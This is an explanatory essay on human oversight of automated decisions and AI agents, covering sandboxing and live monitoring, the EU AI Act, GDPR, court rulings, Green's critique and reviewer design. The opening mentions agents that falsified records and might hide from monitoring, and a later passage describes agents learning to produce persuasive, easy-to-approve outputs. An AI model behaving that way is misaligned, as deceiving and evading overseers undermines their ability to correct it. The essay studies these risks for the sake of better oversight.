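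OpenAI is also putting risky agents in more isolated sandboxes, with two independent barriers between them and the network. Like the emergency braking that Uber restored in its car, these barriers can work even when nobody is paying attention. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block actions, requiring a specific justification for internet access, and checking that agents can solve their tasks in the intended way. This last check probably takes little work, and it removes one of the conditions that preceded both incidents.

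Live monitoring will also give agents a reason to avoid human attention, a reason the agents at OpenAI mostly lacked. Developers could test for this by telling agents in some runs that a person is watching and can stop them, then comparing how often the agents falsify their records with and without the warning.

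## Laws and designs that require a human

OpenAI and AISI chose their own new safeguards after the incidents of July 2026. In lending, employment, policing and war, governments have often imposed a safeguard in advance by requiring that a person have some influence over the outcome. The rules differ in what that person must do, and few require evidence that the person can do it.

### What the rules ask of the person

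Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote a more detailed list from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

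- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The organisation using the system must also give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

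The second item on the list requires only awareness of automation bias, but students in Skitka's simulator who had learned about the bias still followed many wrong instructions. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters for faults like the one in Allegheny County, where hotline workers could correct the scores because they saw the records the scores were based on.

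The Act adds a stricter check for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, according to the full text on activeMind.legal. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

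Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. If the same resemblance fools them both, it could be as many as 20 percent. Adding a second person didn't reduce errors in Skitka's simulator, but her pairs worked together. The Act requires separate checks.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The deadline for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,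 a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

European banks already have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but they can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

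In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for banks to avoid the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated a score for each applicant before banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Whether the rules apply therefore depends on how much the score influences the outcome, and having a bank employee involved doesn't settle that question.

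California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises a similar question. If a manager signs a batch of dismissals without opening the files, the signature does not actually protect workers. A ban like this protects them much more if courts examine how the manager reached the decision, as the EU court did with the banks.

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander could satisfy it by choosing the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance, then letting the weapon select targets on its own.

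### Green's case against these rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but it generally means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

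Green argues that people mostly lack these abilities. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so badly, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training. People also struggle to treat an algorithm's advice as one factor among several. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk. People can make this shift without noticing.

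Some official guidance makes matters worse by treating frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. Suppose software proposes 1,000 loan refusals, 20 of them wrong. A careful officer who overrides ten of the wrong ones agrees with the software 99 percent of the time, and so appears not to be reviewing its decisions. An officer who overrides 150 at random looks independent, but corrects only about three wrong refusals and approves about 147 loans that the bank should have refused.

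Green's second objection is that human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

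An oversight rule can also shift blame down to the people who use the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility than the officers, and his reasoning is similar to Elish's warning about moral crumple zones.

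Even the EU's two-person check might not be enough for such a system. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be false. If, for illustration, two independent checkers each confirm 20 percent of false matches and 95 percent of true ones, about four false matches and four true ones will pass both checks, so about half of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. This example supports Green's view that an agency should fix or abandon a very inaccurate system before it hires people to supervise it.

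### Making the agency prove its case

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to publish a written justification. It would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban however accurate it became. For other uses, it would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgment:

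| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with software only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only software | Mainly people, with software only if research shows a benefit |

If the plan combines people and software, the agency must show that the combination works. Developers would test it first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring it afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

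The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

Later evidence, including the study in which 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the software, mostly supports Green's doubts about accuracy. But that study also reveals a weakness in Green's proposal, which leaves doubtful cases to people by default without requiring proof that they decide well. An agency that compared software only with an ideal could reject a flawed program and keep an even worse human process.

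A trial that uses only working software could also underrate reviewers who, like the Allegheny hotline workers, are most useful when the software fails. An agency should therefore include some deliberately wrong scores in its trials and measure how many the reviewers correct.

### A hearing, an appeal and someone responsible

Someone could accept all of Green's claims about accuracy and still want a human in the process. A refused applicant may want to explain her circumstances, have someone reconsider the decision, and know who is answerable for it. Green partly agrees. He accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, and he cites evidence that people find evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising.

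He is more sceptical of a right to human review after the decision, a right that 12 of the laws in his survey include. The applicant has to know about the right and have the means to use it, and the harm may be done before anyone responds. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications, 200 applicants appeal, and 60 win. If 3 percent of the other 9,800 refusals were also wrong, 294 wrong refusals would go unreviewed.

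Under the Robodebt scheme, the appeals tribunal could hear a person's own account and overturn the debt, but only if that person appealed. An appeal can therefore give one person a fair hearing without making the system safe for everyone else. To achieve both, a bank that automates decisions has to treat successful appeals as evidence about its software and look for the same error in other files.

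Providing someone who is responsible for a decision is harder than providing a hearing. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could have influenced it, knew enough about their situation and were in control of their own actions. If a bank puts an employee's name on a decision, that doesn't by itself meet any of these conditions.

In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had a weaker causal link to a drone crash than overseers who had such a choice. Their feelings don't establish who was responsible, but they fit the account by Sterz and colleagues. An employer that wants reviewers to take responsibility should probably give them real choices. The executive who approved the software is more likely than a reviewer to be responsible for the decision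 to use it at all, and Green also wants the responsibility to lie with that executive.

### Four conditions and one loan reviewer

Sterz and colleagues consider four conditions necessary for effective oversight. Three come from their account of responsibility, and the fourth is that the person wants to do the job properly. The example in the table is a bank employee who reviews loans that the software proposes to refuse.

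| Condition | The reviewer has it if | The reviewer lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can take an action that prevents the harm | She can grant the loan herself | Her objection goes into a file that nobody reads |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and how to prevent it | She sees the payslips and the reasons for the refusal | She sees only a score |
| Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out | She has manageable hours and varied work | She can't concentrate after hundreds of similar files |
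| Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk | The bank rewards careful decisions | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

A reviewer who lacks any one of these can't make up for it with the other three. For example, a better explanation of the score won't help a reviewer who is too tired to read it or has no authority to grant the loan.

A measure can help with one condition and harm another. If the bank requires a written explanation for each override, the reviewer may look more closely at the evidence, but she may also let a doubtful refusal stand to avoid writing one. Requiring explanations for a random sample of all her decisions, whether she accepts or overrides the system, would make neither choice easier than the other.

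Faas and colleagues connect the conditions to how employers design the job. Stimulating work with some autonomy should help people stay attentive, and satisfying work may encourage good intentions, though it can't stop someone who wants to do harm.

The conditions are more useful for identifying jobs that no reviewer could do well than for proving that a reviewer is effective. Knowing enough about the risk includes recognising which refusals are wrong, and reviewers in most of the experiments lacked this ability. As with the bail judges, only comparing decisions with outcomes can show whether a reviewer has it, so the bank would still have to measure the reviewer's catch rate and false block rate.

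Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions cannot see some harms. If the software refuses women slightly more often than men with similar finances, each refusal may look reasonable, and someone has to compare thousands of decisions to see the pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers monitor results over time and can retrain or redesign the system. They add a third layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts.

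### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies systems by how a person's input affects the result. It treats the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source whose answers a program can use in its calculations. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, and simply stopping the program doesn't count as a result.

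| Type | Route planner | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: no real queries | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The officer accepts or stops one proposed loan |
| Endpoint action: one real query, whose answer is the result | The driver picks one of several routes | The officer picks one of several loan offers |
| Involved interaction: more than one real query | The driver helps choose times, stops and types of route along the way | The officer explains a gap in the applicant's income, and the software then calculates new offers to discuss |

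The route planner is the paper's example, and the loan software works the same way. Under this classification, an officer whose signature is required may still be doing trivial monitoring, because she can block the software's proposal but not improve it. Even so, she can prevent a disastrous loan by refusing to sign.

The paper favours involved interaction for "meaningful" oversight, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. Splitting a choice into smaller questions also makes it manageable. A driver can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but couldn't choose from a list of the roughly one million combinations of answers.

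However, the classification measures a person's opportunities to influence the result, and people may not use them. The paper suggests that SCHUFA could have avoided its legal trouble with a more interactive process that broke the habit of following the score. Experience with coding agents gives reason to doubt this, since users who face many prompts tend to approve them without much thought. The paper acknowledges the risk of fatigue but, being theoretical, doesn't compare how many errors people catch under each type.

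More interaction also makes it harder to work out who caused a bad result. The paper looks for a solution in British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

Parliament reversed this rule for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could claim the full amount from any liable employer. That may be the better model for loans, because a refused applicant would struggle to work out how much of the fault lies with the reviewer, the bank or the software company. She could claim the full amount from the bank, which could then recover a share from the software company.

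### Proposals for better oversight

Mitchell and colleagues add to Bainbridge's warning about lost skills by describing how weaker oversight could change the way AI agents behave. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success and train on it, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. This extends Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers could reduce the risk by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

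Their proposals fall into several groups:

- **Making people think before they approve.** The agent could ask users to record their own view first, or ask what evidence would change their mind.
- **Asking for fewer decisions.** The agent could work freely within set limits, finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgment.
- **Monitoring the reviewer.** An employer could plant known errors, or look for reviews that get faster while the work gets more complicated.
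- **Protecting skill and attention.** Reviewers could take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- **Changing the incentives.** Employers could drop targets for volume and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output.

The last proposal is hard to apply to coding agents, because the person approving a command is usually the one who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring also has problems. An employer could use the data to discipline staff, and a reviewer who knows that fast reviews look suspicious can leave a file open without reading it.

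Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these proposals, but other researchers have tested versions of some of them:

| Design | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the machine's | Laboratory experiments found less distortion from wrong advice | Whether people keep it up through a long queue |
| Ask people about fewer cases | The MASAI trial removed the second reader from most mammograms without missing more cancers | Whether it works when the software is worse at finding difficult cases |
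| Plant test errors | Anthropic's experiment measured how often testers caught one | Whether regular planting makes reviewers catch more real errors |
| Reserve irreversible actions for people | Overman and Bayati trained software to ask about risky steps, with a model playing the human | Whether real people read rare requests more carefully |
| Hand the task back to people at intervals | A flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1996 found that people then noticed more automation failures | Whether it preserves skill over years |

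Requiring people to record their own judgment before seeing the system's output has some of the most direct evidence supporting it. However, it saves the least work, and Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept systems that force them to think this way.

Asking a person less often is more practical for large volumes of decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, in which software returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Designers can choose how often the set must contain the right answer, for example 95 percent of the time. If the set contains a single answer, the software acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. But the guarantee holds only on average, so the software will sometimes act on a single wrong answer that no person reviews.

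Planted errors can show whether reviewers still catch mistakes in the cases they see, but the method is slow. If a loan reviewer handles 1,000 files a month and the bank plants an error in 1 percent of them, it will take five months to plant 50. If she catches 40, her catch rate is 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 70 to 90 percent. The bank could get a faster answer by pooling results across reviewers, which would also make it harder to use the test against any one of them. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because catching an obvious error such as an extra zero doesn't show that reviewers would catch subtler ones.

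Reserving irreversible actions for people makes sense when such actions are rare, as they seem to be for coding agents. Someone must decide what counts as irreversible, and the answer can depend on whose loss it is. A bank can reverse a mortgage refusal a month later, but by then the seller may have sold the house to someone else. A bank that considered the applicant's losses would have a person review a refusal before sending it if the applicant had a purchase deadline, and could leave many other refusals to be reviewed on appeal.
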